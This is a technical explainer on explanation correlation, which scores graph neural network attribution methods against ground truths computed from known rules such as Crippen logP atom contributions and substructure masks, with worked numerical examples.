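# Explanation correlation: scoring graph neural network attributions against a computed ground truth

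## What is being compared when a GNN's explanation is scored?

Explanation correlation is a score for explanations of graph neural networks (GNNs), which are neural networks that take a graph as input. An explanation method gives each part of the graph a number for its importance to one prediction. For some tasks, a known rule determines what those numbers should be. Explanation correlation is the Pearson correlation between the method's numbers and the rule's. Papers report it, or a close variant that uses another statistic, as attribution accuracy, explanation accuracy, plausibility, concordance or Pearson correlation with ground truth.

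Much of the work concerns molecules. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties such as solubility or toxicity and want to know which atoms drive a prediction. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) write in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* that the difficulty of getting such explanations limits the use of machine learning among medicinal chemists.

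### A molecule as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, though hydrogen atoms usually have no node. Ethanol then has three nodes in a row: carbon, carbon, oxygen. Each node starts with a list of numbers, called its features, that describes the atom, such as (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen.

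Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier designs fit one scheme. In its message-passing phase, every node adds up the messages from its neighbours and updates its own state:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j\in N(i)}M(h_i,h_j,e_{ij})\Big)$$

The current state of node $i$ is $h_i$, its neighbours are $N(i)$, and $e_{ij}$ holds the features of the edge between $i$ and $j$. Training sets the message function $M$ and the update function $U$, both of which may differ from round to round. After $T$ rounds, a node's state carries information from up to $T$ bonds away. A readout function then turns all the final states into one prediction, which must not depend on the order of the nodes because the atoms of a molecule have no natural order.

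In a toy version with invented weights, each message is the neighbour's state, the update adds the messages to the node's own state, and there is one round. The end carbon goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The middle carbon, which is next to a carbon and an oxygen, goes to (2, 1), and the oxygen goes to (1, 1). The readout sums the states to (5, 2) and weights the first entry by 0.2 and the second by −1, so the prediction is 0.2 × 5 − 1 × 2 = −1. A real GNN has many more features per atom, usually several rounds, and nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

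### Attributions and the methods that produce them

An attribution assigns a number to each node, edge or feature for its contribution to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever the network responds to, such as a black image. For molecules, an attribution is commonly one real number per atom, positive if the atom raises the prediction and negative if it lowers it. An explainer is a method that produces attributions for a trained model.

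The simplest explainer, gradient times input, multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's example is $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays level after that. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the only input gets no credit.

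Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope for each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the change in that feature. The attributions then add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. On a graph, someone has to choose the baseline. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues kept the input graph's bonds but set the type of every atom and bond to "unspecified".

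*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for image recognition. CAM needs a network that ends by pooling the final states and applying a single layer of weights. Each node's attribution is its term in that weighted sum, $w^\top h_i$, so the attributions sum to the output, apart from any constant term.

Occlusion removes one node at a time and measures how much the output falls. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the output for the full input minus the output with feature $x_i$ set to zero. *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* applies the same procedure to molecules under the name node masking, setting all of an atom's features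 to zero.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. Add the inputs one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R\cup i)-v(S^R)\right]$$

Here $S^R$ is the set of inputs that precede $i$ in order $R$, and $v$ is the model's output when it has only those inputs. Twenty atoms can be ordered in more than 10¹⁸ ways, so in practice researchers sample orders. *Learning molecular determinants of selective small-molecule partitioning across biomolecular condensates*, for example, starts from a molecule with all atom features at zero and restores the atoms in random orders.

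*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) describes GNNExplainer as a method that puts a weight between 0 and 1 on every edge and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the weighted graph yields the original prediction. Common implementations add penalties that keep the retained part of the graph small and push the weights towards 0 or 1. The final weights are the attributions. Because they cannot be negative, an edge that counts against the prediction gets a similar weight to an edge that has no effect.

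These methods can disagree even about a function that is fully understood. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), which gives an output of 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of the output to $x_1$, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Occlusion attributes 1 to each input, because setting either to 0 makes the output 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the first two results "somewhat subjective". The choice of how to divide an output among inputs that act together is a credit convention, and no experiment on the function can settle it.

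### Rule, model and explainer

Any score against ground truth involves three objects. The task's rule is the known function that assigns the labels or target values. The trained model is another function, fitted to examples of the rule's output. The explainer is a procedure applied to the model.

The ethanol example illustrates all three. Suppose the rule adds 0.5 for every carbon and −2 for every oxygen. Its value for ethanol is −1, exactly the toy network's prediction. But the network counts each atom once for itself and once more for every neighbour. This makes little difference for short alcohols with the oxygen at the end of the chain. The network predicts −1.6 for methanol, where the rule gives −1.5, and −0.4 for propanol, where the rule gives −0.5. A test set of such alcohols would make the network look nearly perfect. For dimethyl ether, however, which has the same atoms as ethanol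 but with the oxygen in the middle, the network predicts −2.2 while the rule still gives −1.

| Atom in ethanol | Rule | Gradient times input | CAM | Deletion of the atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Middle carbon | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Oxygen | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Sum | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

The arithmetic in every column is correct. Because the toy network is linear, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion by zeroing all give the same numbers as gradient times input, provided the baseline is zero. CAM gives the middle carbon a negative score because that atom's state includes the oxygen's feature after one round of messages. Deleting an atom also removes the messages it would have received, so the last column differs from occlusion by zeroing. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of networks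 with hand-set weights, removes this difference by design, because an atom with zeroed features in its main networks can neither send nor receive a message.

The usual procedure, described in Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, is to choose a graph problem and an architecture, train the model, run an explainer on its predictions, and compare the result with the ground truth that comes with the problem. This compares one list of numbers from the explainer with another from the problem's rule. Neither list contains the model's own contributions, meaning the attributions that would correctly describe the model under a stated credit convention.

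A poor score therefore has at least two possible causes. Matuszek and colleagues note that an unexpected attribution is not enough to determine whether the explainer has failed or the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern other than the rule that predicts the labels well on the available data. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between a faulty model, a faulty attribution method and artefacts of altering the input, so they turned to axioms.

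### Where the ground truth comes from

Nobody has a formula for which pixels make a photograph a picture of a butterfly, so evaluators have relied on human judgement, for instance by measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a box someone drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the problem with this in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where integrated gradients also highlighted part of the leaf, which is outside the butterfly but may well have helped the network. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call this kind of human judgement subjective, expensive and time-consuming for both text and images.

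For graph tasks, a researcher can write down the labelling rule and compute the ground-truth attributions from it. If the label is "contains a benzene ring", a short program finds the ring, marks its atoms 1 and marks all others 0. If the target is a sum, the terms of the sum are the ground truth. *MEGAN* (2022) uses 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes, whose target value is the total of fixed contributions from certain small subgraphs, plus a little noise. In chemistry, the Crippen model is a table of atom-type weights that predicts logP, a measure of how a compound divides between water and octanol. Each atom's weight can be its ground-truth attribution. An artificial image task could also have a written rule, but molecules have the advantage that such rules apply to real examples.

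Computing the ground truth removes the human annotator, but it still requires choices about which atoms get credit. A molecule may contain two benzene rings, either of which would justify the label. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept the first ring, the second or both, and score the explanation against whichever option matches best. Matuszek and colleagues mark every atom in every occurrence of the pattern they look for. Giving all six atoms of a ring equal credit is also a convention.

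The rule used as ground truth must also be the one that determines the labels. Henderson and colleagues found low correlations on a logP task from an existing benchmark, which they attributed to the task using measured solubilities as training labels but Crippen's logP weights as ground truth. The two properties are correlated but not the same, so a model can predict solubility well without following the logP weights.

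### True to the data, true to the model

The common name for the underlying choice comes from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). The paper discusses Shapley values for tabular data, which require deciding what the model's output is when only some of the features are known. The observational approach fills in the missing features with values that are typical given the known ones, while the interventional approach draws them independently of the known ones. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so a feature with a coefficient of zero gets zero credit.

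The observational version can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, but observational values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

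Which behaviour is right depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. With a model of loan default, Chen and colleagues replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the feature ranked most important, and the predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses the model only to learn about the cells. To imitate that case, they took real gene-expression data and built an artificial response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model and found that the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

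The gene experiment scored explanations against a known rule, and the method that credits features the model does not use scored higher. Agreement with the rule can therefore improve when an explanation departs from the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy.

A computed ground truth describes the data, while faithfulness usually means how accurately an attribution reflects what the trained model uses. Some recent papers measure faithfulness and agreement with the ground truth separately. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) presents a GNN whose output is by construction the sum of the contributions it reports, and treats those contributions as faithful for that reason. It then tests "plausibility", the recovery of the known pattern,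 with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant node scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. *MolLedger* (2026) calls its AUROC against known atom properties "concordance", and equates faithfulness with whether the atom scores add up to the prediction. Adding up to the prediction is a weak requirement for attributions in general. In the ethanol table, gradient times input and CAM both add up to −1 but give the middle carbon opposite signs.

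Metric names also don't identify the statistic used. "Explanation accuracy" in *MEGAN* is an AUROC. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' "attribution accuracy" is an AUROC for classification and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for regression, while Henderson and colleagues report the Pearson correlation on the same regression task. "Faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use it for whether attribution accuracy falls along with the model's predictive performance as they gradually damage the training data. Matuszek and colleagues use it for an AUROC against ground truth, which is defensible in their case because they set the weights of each network by hand to carry out the rule.

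## How is explanation correlation computed?

Take a graph with $n$ nodes. The rule gives every node a true contribution, which makes up the vector $g=(g_1,\dots,g_n)$, and the explainer gives every node an attribution, which makes up $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The explanation correlation for that graph is the Pearson correlation of the two vectors:

$$r(a,g)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

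Here $\bar a$ and $\bar g$ are the averages over the nodes. The numerator is large when the nodes with above-average contributions also have above-average attributions. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. An explainer's score on a test set is usually the average of $r$ over the graphs.

In the ethanol table from the previous section, the rule's column is (0.5, 0.5, −2) and the CAM column is (0.4, −0.6, −0.8). Both average −0.33, so the deviations are (0.83, 0.83, −1.67) and (0.73, −0.27, −0.47). Multiplying these atom by atom and adding the products gives 1.17. Dividing by the denominator of the correlation formula, 1.86, gives $r$ = 0.63. For the same network and prediction, gradient times input scores 0.998 and deletion scores 0.94.

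Most decisions that affect a published score are made before or after applying this formula: how to construct $g$, how to reduce the explainer's output to $a$, and how to average the results.

### From the rule to a ground-truth vector

The simplest rules are sums, and the main example in chemistry is the Crippen model of logP. Wildman and Crippen (1999), in *Prediction of Physiochemical Parameters by Atomic Contributions*, fitted 68 atomic contributions to 9,920 molecules, with an $r^2$ of 0.918 and a standard deviation of 0.677 logP units. The model looks up each atom's type and adds the contributions:

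$$\log P=\sum_t n_t\,c_t$$

where $n_t$ is the number of atoms of type $t$ and $c_t$ is that type's contribution. An atom's type depends on its surroundings. The Durrant Lab, whose MolModa software uses the model, lists the neighbouring atoms, aromaticity and bonding as the deciding factors. The imperfect fit to real compounds does no harm in a benchmark whose labels are Crippen values, because the sum is then the exact rule.

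RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, implements the model and can include hydrogen atoms in the calculation. Since hydrogens usually have no node in the graph, someone has to decide where their contributions go. Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, add them to the nearest non-hydrogen atom. For ethanol this gives:

| Atom | Own contribution | Its hydrogens | Ground truth |
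|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 0.1441 | 3 × 0.1230 | 0.5131 |
| Middle carbon | −0.2035 | 2 × 0.1230 | 0.0425 |
| Oxygen | −0.2893 | −0.2677 | −0.5570 |
| Sum | −0.3487 | 0.3473 | −0.0014 |

The first and last columns of numbers correlate at 0.92. An explainer that exactly recovered the version without hydrogens would therefore score 0.92, not 1, against the version with hydrogens.

The Crippen model is additive over atom types, which is slightly different from being additive over atoms. Replacing ethanol's oxygen with a hydrogen gives ethane, which has a logP of 1.0262. The change attributable to the oxygen is then −1.0276, almost twice its listed contribution, because the carbon next to it changes type and gains 0.4706. So even this ground truth depends on a convention for assigning credit. Each atom gets its value from the table, and the oxygen's effect on the carbon is counted in the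 carbon's value.

A researcher can also adapt $g$ to the explainer. Rasmussen and colleagues did this for a model that takes molecular fragments as input, where an atom is "removed" by removing every fragment that contains it. They gave each atom the summed contributions of everything removed with it, and the mean $r$ for the same attributions rose from 0.46 to 0.74.

If a rule tests for the presence of a subgraph, $g$ is usually a mask that assigns 1 to the subgraph's atoms and 0 to the rest. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides masks for seven such tasks on 50,000 real molecules. The rules include "contains a boron atom", "contains any of 480 patterns known to disturb laboratory assays" and "has more than four rings". *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026)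 uses signed masks for pairs of similar compounds that differ greatly in potency. It assigns 0 to the atoms the two share, +1 to the atoms found only in the more potent compound and −1 to those found only in the less potent one. These labels assume that the differing atoms cause the measured difference in potency, so they are weaker evidence than labels computed from a known rule.

A mask gives every atom in the pattern the same credit, whatever its part in the rule. Shapley values of the rule itself can give atoms different credit according to their part in it. Proszewska and colleagues define $\nu(S)$ as the rule's output, 0 or 1, after every atom outside $S$ is deleted along with its bonds. They use the Shapley values of $\nu$ as the ground truth, which requires no trained model.

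Suppose the rule is "contains fluorine and a carbonyl group", and a molecule has two fluorine atoms and one carbonyl, which consists of a carbon and an oxygen. When these four atoms are added in random order, a fluorine changes the answer from 0 to 1 only if it arrives after the carbon and the oxygen but before the other fluorine. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each fluorine gets 1/12. The carbon and the oxygen split the remaining 5/6 equally and get 5/12 each. They score higher because the rule requires both of them but only one of the fluorines, a difference that the mask (1, 1, 1, 1) does not record.

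Computing exact Shapley values normally requires evaluating the rule on all $2^n$ subsets of a molecule's $n$ atoms. For most B-XAIC rules, only the atoms in the pattern matter, so the calculation stays small however large the molecule is. Ring counting is the exception because it depends on all the rings at once, and Proszewska and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 ring atoms.

Deleting atoms can also produce false matches. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that RDKit fills the valence left by a broken bond with hydrogen, so a pattern that depends on hydrogen counts can match an environment that was not in the original molecule. Proszewska and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating their rules on the bare graph.

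### From the explainer's output to one number per node

Many explainers return more numbers than there are nodes. Integrated gradients gives one for each feature of each node, and GNNExplainer gives one for each edge. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues have ground truth only for nodes in their benchmark, so they sum each node's feature attributions and split each edge's attribution equally between its two end nodes. Both operations preserve the total, so if the original attributions add up to the change in the output, the node scores do too.

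Summing an atom's feature attributions lets opposite signs cancel, so an atom with attributions of +3 and −3 scores 0, the same as an atom the model ignores. Summing magnitudes gives 6 instead, but the result no longer shows whether the atom raises or lowers the prediction. The same choice arises when atom scores are combined further. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* sums atom attributions into fragment scores and reports four versions, using signed values or magnitudes, each with and without division by the number of atoms. Without the division, a fragment can score higher just because it has more atoms.

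Splitting edge scores itself favors atoms with many bonds. If both bonds in ethanol have a score of 1, the end carbon and the oxygen receive 0.5 each, and the middle carbon receives 1. Even if every node and edge has a random score between 0 and 1, as in the control used by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, a node with $d$ edges has an expected score of $0.5+0.25d$ after the split.

This may explain why Henderson and colleagues' random attributions on the Crippen task have a mean correlation of about −0.09 in all eight settings, when unbiased random scores would average zero. A bias towards atoms with many bonds would produce a negative correlation if those atoms tend to have lower Crippen contributions. Whatever the cause, a random control that goes through the same reduction as the real attributions is a better reference point than an assumed zero.

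### What the correlation responds to

Suppose $g=(2,1,0,-1,-2)$ and the explainer returns $3g+5$, which is (11, 8, 5, 2, −1). The mean attribution is 5, so the deviations are (6, 3, 0, −3, −6). The mean of $g$ is 0, so its deviations are $g$ itself. The numerator is 12 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 12 = 30 and the denominator is $\sqrt{90}\times\sqrt{10}=30$, so $r=1$.

The same thing happens for any $a$. Adding a constant to every attribution moves the mean by the same amount, so the deviations from the mean don't change. Multiplying by a constant $c$ multiplies the numerator by $c$ and the denominator by $|c|$, so $r$ is unchanged if $c$ is positive and changes sign if $c$ is negative.

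Correlation is unaffected by the scale of the attributions, which is often an advantage. Rasmussen and colleagues found that attributions from their removal method did not add up to the prediction and differed so much in magnitude from the Crippen contributions that simple subtraction was uninformative. Correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every attribution, which is harder to defend. In the example, the attributions add up to 25 while the true contributions add up to 0, and the fourth node has an attribution of +2 although it lowers the target value. A chemist who reads positive as "raises logP" would be wrong about that atom, despite the perfect score.

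The attribution $5+0.001g$ also scores 1, although the five nodes would look identical on any ordinary colour scale. If either the attributions or $g$ are constant across the nodes, the denominator is zero and $r$ is undefined. For example, all six carbon atoms of benzene have the same Crippen type and hydrogen count, so no explanation of benzene's logP has an explanation correlation. In software, rounding errors can produce an arbitrary value between −1 and 1 in such cases, so it is safer to test for constant vectors before dividing.

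If the explainer instead returns the absolute values of $g$, its scores are (2, 1, 0, 1, 2), with mean 1.2 and deviations (0.8, −0.2, −1.2, −0.2, 0.8). The numerator is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 − 1.6 = 0, so $r=0$ even though every magnitude is right.

This matters for explainers such as GNNExplainer, whose scores cannot be negative. How much the missing signs lower $r$ depends on the molecule. If every contribution is positive or zero, the absolute values equal the contributions and $r$ is 1.

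One remedy is to compare a non-negative attribution with $|g|$, which tests whether the explainer finds the important atoms but ignores the direction of their effect. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) scores its synthetic graphs both by the true nodes' share of all absolute attribution and by their share of the positive attribution. An explainer that gives the true nodes large negative scores does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

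Running the explainer on the wrong class can also reverse the sign of the correlation. In a two-class model with a single output, gradient-based attributions for one class are the negatives of those for the other, so this mistake turns an $r$ of 0.8 into −0.8. A strongly negative average is therefore worth checking for set-up errors like this before it is interpreted.

Finally, a single extreme node can decide the result. With $g=(10,0,0,0,0)$ and $a=(10,1,-1,1,-1)$, both means are 2. The deviations are (8, −2, −2, −2, −2) and (8, −1, −3, −1, −3), so the numerator is 64 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 6 = 80 and

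$$r=\frac{80}{\sqrt{80}\,\sqrt{84}}=0.98$$

The first node supplies 64 of the 80 units. That seems fair here, since the other attributions are small errors around zero. But if $g=(10,1,-1,1,-1)$ and $a=(10,-1,1,-1,1)$, the explainer has the wrong sign on four of the five nodes, and $r$ is still $76/84 \approx 0.90$. Without the first node, $r$ would be −1. In a molecule where one atom's contribution is much larger than the others, a high correlation mostly means that the explainer found that atom.

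### When the ground truth is a mask

If $k$ of the $n$ nodes belong to the pattern, let $p=k/n$. Write $\bar a_1$ for the mean attribution inside the mask, $\bar a_0$ for the mean outside it, and $s_a$ for the standard deviation of all the attributions, calculated with $n$ as the divisor. The numerator of $r$ becomes $n\,p(1-p)(\bar a_1-\bar a_0)$, the square root for $g$ becomes $\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, and the one for $a$ is $\sqrt{n}\,s_a$. Dividing gives

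$$r=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_0}{s_a}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is the point-biserial correlation. It measures how far apart the means of the two groups of nodes are, in units of the overall standard deviation, adjusted for the size of the mask.

The correlation equals 1 only if the attributions take exactly two values, a higher one everywhere inside the mask and a lower one everywhere outside. Suppose the molecule with two fluorines and a carbonyl has ten atoms, and an explainer returns the exact Shapley values of the rule, which are 1/12 for two atoms, 5/12 for two others and 0 for the remaining six. The means are 0.25 inside and 0 outside, $s_a$ is 0.162 and $p$ is 0.4, so $r$ is 0.76. The score is almost a quarter below 1 because the credit is uneven within the mask, even though the rule itself gives those atoms unequal credit. The AUROC is 1, since all four pattern atoms rank above the rest.

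An explainer that concentrates on part of a pattern loses more correlation. If half of a twelve-atom molecule is a benzene ring and the explainer marks only one ring atom, it scores 0.30 against the six-atom mask. Whether that is a poor explanation depends on the model, which might detect the ring from one atom's state after a few rounds of message passing.

The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ also makes scores hard to compare across tasks. In B-XAIC, the pattern covers on average 4.1% of the atoms in positive molecules for the boron task and 64% for the ring-counting task. If an explainer's scores were on average two standard deviations higher inside the mask than outside, with the same spread in both groups, $r$ would be 0.37 for boron and 0.69 for rings at those proportions. The AUROC would be 0.92 for both tasks if the scores in each group were normally distributed. An average of $r$ over several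 mask tasks therefore depends partly on how large the patterns are, and an explainer may score higher on rings than on boron for that reason alone.

When the pattern is absent, $g$ is zero everywhere and neither $r$ nor the AUROC is defined. In some datasets this is true of most molecules. In the boron task, for example, 97.8% contain no boron. An evaluation that leaves these molecules out doesn't test whether the explainer marks a pattern that isn't there.

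Proszewska and colleagues score graphs without the pattern separately. A graph gets 1 if none of its attributions is an outlier and 0 otherwise. An outlier is a score more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) below the first quartile or above the third. Like $r$, this test is unaffected by the scale and offset of the attributions. The test is coarse, but it adds new information. For one of their trained GNNs, integrated gradients averages an AUROC of 0.85 on molecules that contain the pattern, but only 0.39 on this test for molecules that don't.

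### Averaging over graphs

For a test set of $M$ graphs, the usual summary is

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r\big(a^{(m)},g^{(m)}\big)$$

The alternative is to put the nodes of all graphs into one long list and calculate a single correlation. The two can disagree completely. Let the first graph have $g=(0,1)$ and $a=(1,0)$, and the second $g=(10,11)$ and $a=(11,10)$. In each graph the explainer ranks the two nodes the wrong way round, so $r=-1$ in both and the average is −1. The pooled lists are $g=(0,1,10,11)$ and $a=(1,0,11,10)$. Both have a mean of 5.5, and

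$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{24.75\times 4}{101}=\frac{99}{101}=0.98$$

To see where the 99 comes from, split the pooled numerator into a part within graphs and a part between them:

$$\sum_m\sum_{i\in m}(a_i-\bar a_m)(g_i-\bar g_m)\;+\;\sum_m n_m(\bar a_m-\bar a)(\bar g_m-\bar g)$$

where $\bar a_m$ and $\bar g_m$ are the means for graph $m$, and $n_m$ is its number of nodes. The first part is −1 and the second is 100. The pooled score is high because the explainer gives larger numbers to the graph with larger contributions, which any attribution that adds up to a reasonably accurate prediction will tend to do. That has no bearing on which atoms matter within a molecule.

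Pooling can also give good explanations a low score. If two graphs both have $g=(0,1)$ and the explainer returns (0, 1) for one and (100, 101) for the other, $r$ is 1 in each graph but 0.01 after pooling. The per-graph version is the better default because an attribution is meant to explain one prediction. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, both Sanchez-Lengeling's and Henderson's groups compared the vectors molecule by molecule. Henderson and colleagues' experiment also includes a separate Pearson correlation, between predicted and actual target values across molecules, which measures the model's accuracy.

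With some ground truths, atoms from different compounds have to be pooled. Shi and colleagues calculate a rank correlation on the atoms that differ between two paired compounds. Within one compound, all of those atoms have the same label, so the correlation is undefined unless the list includes atoms from at least two compounds. A difference in the overall level of attributions between the two compounds then counts as agreement. This is partly intended, because the labels encode which compound is more potent.

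The average over graphs also has weaknesses. It gives a molecule with four atoms the same weight as one with forty, and short vectors produce extreme correlations by chance. If the attributions are a random reordering of fixed numbers, $r$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The standard deviation is 0.71 for a molecule with three atoms and 0.17 for one with 35, about the average size in B-XAIC. With two atoms, $r$ can only be −1 or 1. A score of 0.63 for ethanol, as in the first calculation, could therefore easily arise by chance, while an average of 0.63 over a thousand larger molecules could not easily do so.

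A histogram of per-graph values is also useful, because an average hides the shape of the distribution. Rasmussen and colleagues found two peaks in their agreement scores for a GNN, one close to perfect agreement, so the mean described few of the molecules. A report should also state how many graphs were left out because $r$ was undefined. Counting them as 0 instead can change the average considerably when the pattern is rare.

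### Other measures of agreement

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau is the proportion of node pairs in the right order minus the proportion in the wrong order, with a correction for ties in the version used here. Cosine similarity is the Pearson formula without subtracting the means. Their values for the examples so far, and for two new ones, are as follows.

| True contributions $g$ | Attributions $a$ | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Cosine |
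|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | (11, 8, 5, 2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | (2, 1, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | (8, 1, 0, −1, −8) | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| (10, 1, −1, 1, −1) | (10, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.92 |
| (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.60 |

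Cosine similarity depends on where zero is, so the shifted attribution in the first row loses a third of its score. The price appears in the last row, where an explainer that gives every node the same number scores 0.60. The exact relation to Pearson's $r$ follows from splitting each vector into its mean and its deviations, which are perpendicular to each other:

$$\cos(a,g)=r\,\sqrt{1-u^2}\,\sqrt{1-v^2}+uv$$

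Here $u$ and $v$ are the cosines of $a$ and $g$, respectively, with the constant vector (1, …, 1). The term $uv$ raises an explainer's score when it gets the overall sign right, regardless of how it distributes attribution among individual atoms.

Rasmussen and colleagues chose cosine similarity, which they call overlap, and compared it with Pearson's $r$ for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, trained on Crippen values. The averages were close, at 0.54 for the cosine and 0.46 for $r$. But for two of the four molecules they examined in detail, $r$ was 0.61 and 0.63, well above its average, while the cosine was 0.48 and 0.49, slightly below its average. They concluded that $r$ occasionally overestimates the agreement. In one of those molecules, every attribution was negative although the predicted logP was positive. Pearson's $r$ does not detect this kind of error because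 it subtracts the mean.

Their objection is stronger for explainers that work by removal, where an attribution of zero means that removing the atom changes nothing, than for methods whose zero point is arbitrary. The cosine also needs a control. When Rasmussen and colleagues spread the predicted logP evenly over all atoms, the result had an average cosine of 0.32 with the ground truth, despite containing no information about any particular atom. A cosine of 0.54 is best compared with that figure.

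The rank-based measures depend only on the order of the nodes, so they are a sensible choice when nobody expects the attributions to be proportional to the contributions. In the third row the explainer exaggerates the large contributions, and both measures stay at 1. The fifth row shows that they resist a dominant node. Kendall's tau is 0 there because equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order. Rank-based measures are also useful for comparing explainers with different scales. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, for example, uses a per-molecule Spearman correlation to measure how far integrated gradients and GNNExplainer agree about a molecule's fragments.

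Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau handle ties poorly. In the fourth row, four nodes have a true contribution of exactly zero and the explainer gives them slightly different values. If those values shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.001 and −0.001, Pearson's $r$ rises to almost exactly 1, but Spearman's rho stays at 0.75 and Kendall's tau at 0.71. Crippen contributions contain many such ties, because atoms of the same type with the same number of hydrogens have identical values. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, who use Kendall's tau on that task, therefore set a stricter standard than Henderson and colleagues, who use Pearson's $r$, and the two sets of scores are not interchangeable.

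For a mask, ties are so extensive that the rank correlations have a ceiling. If no two attributions are equal, Spearman's rho and the AUROC are linked by

$$\rho\approx(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

A perfect ranking then scores at most about 0.87, when the mask covers half of the nodes, and only about 0.34 when it covers 4.1% of them. The ceiling also applies to Shi and colleagues' rank correlation, whose labels are only +1 or −1, so a value of 0.6 there means better agreement than it would on a task with continuous contributions.

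The AUROC has no such ceiling, which makes it the natural statistic for masks. It requires each node to be classed as relevant or irrelevant, so using it with additive contributions means choosing a cut-off and discarding their sizes. It also doesn't measure how clearly the explainer separates the two groups, so pattern atoms at 0.51 and the rest at 0.50 give a perfect score. For signed masks, Shi and colleagues calculate one AUROC for the atoms that should raise activity and another, with the attributions negated, for those that should lower it. *MolLedger* attaches a sign to each known atom property, so that low scores for an atom count as agreement if the property should reduce the prediction.

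Pearson's $r$ suits additive contributions such as Crippen's because it uses their sizes as well as their order and does not reward a uniform attribution. Also reporting the cosine would reveal attributions with the wrong zero point, and a rank correlation would reveal molecules in which one atom produces most of the score.

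## What does a value near one imply, and why does that depend on the model?

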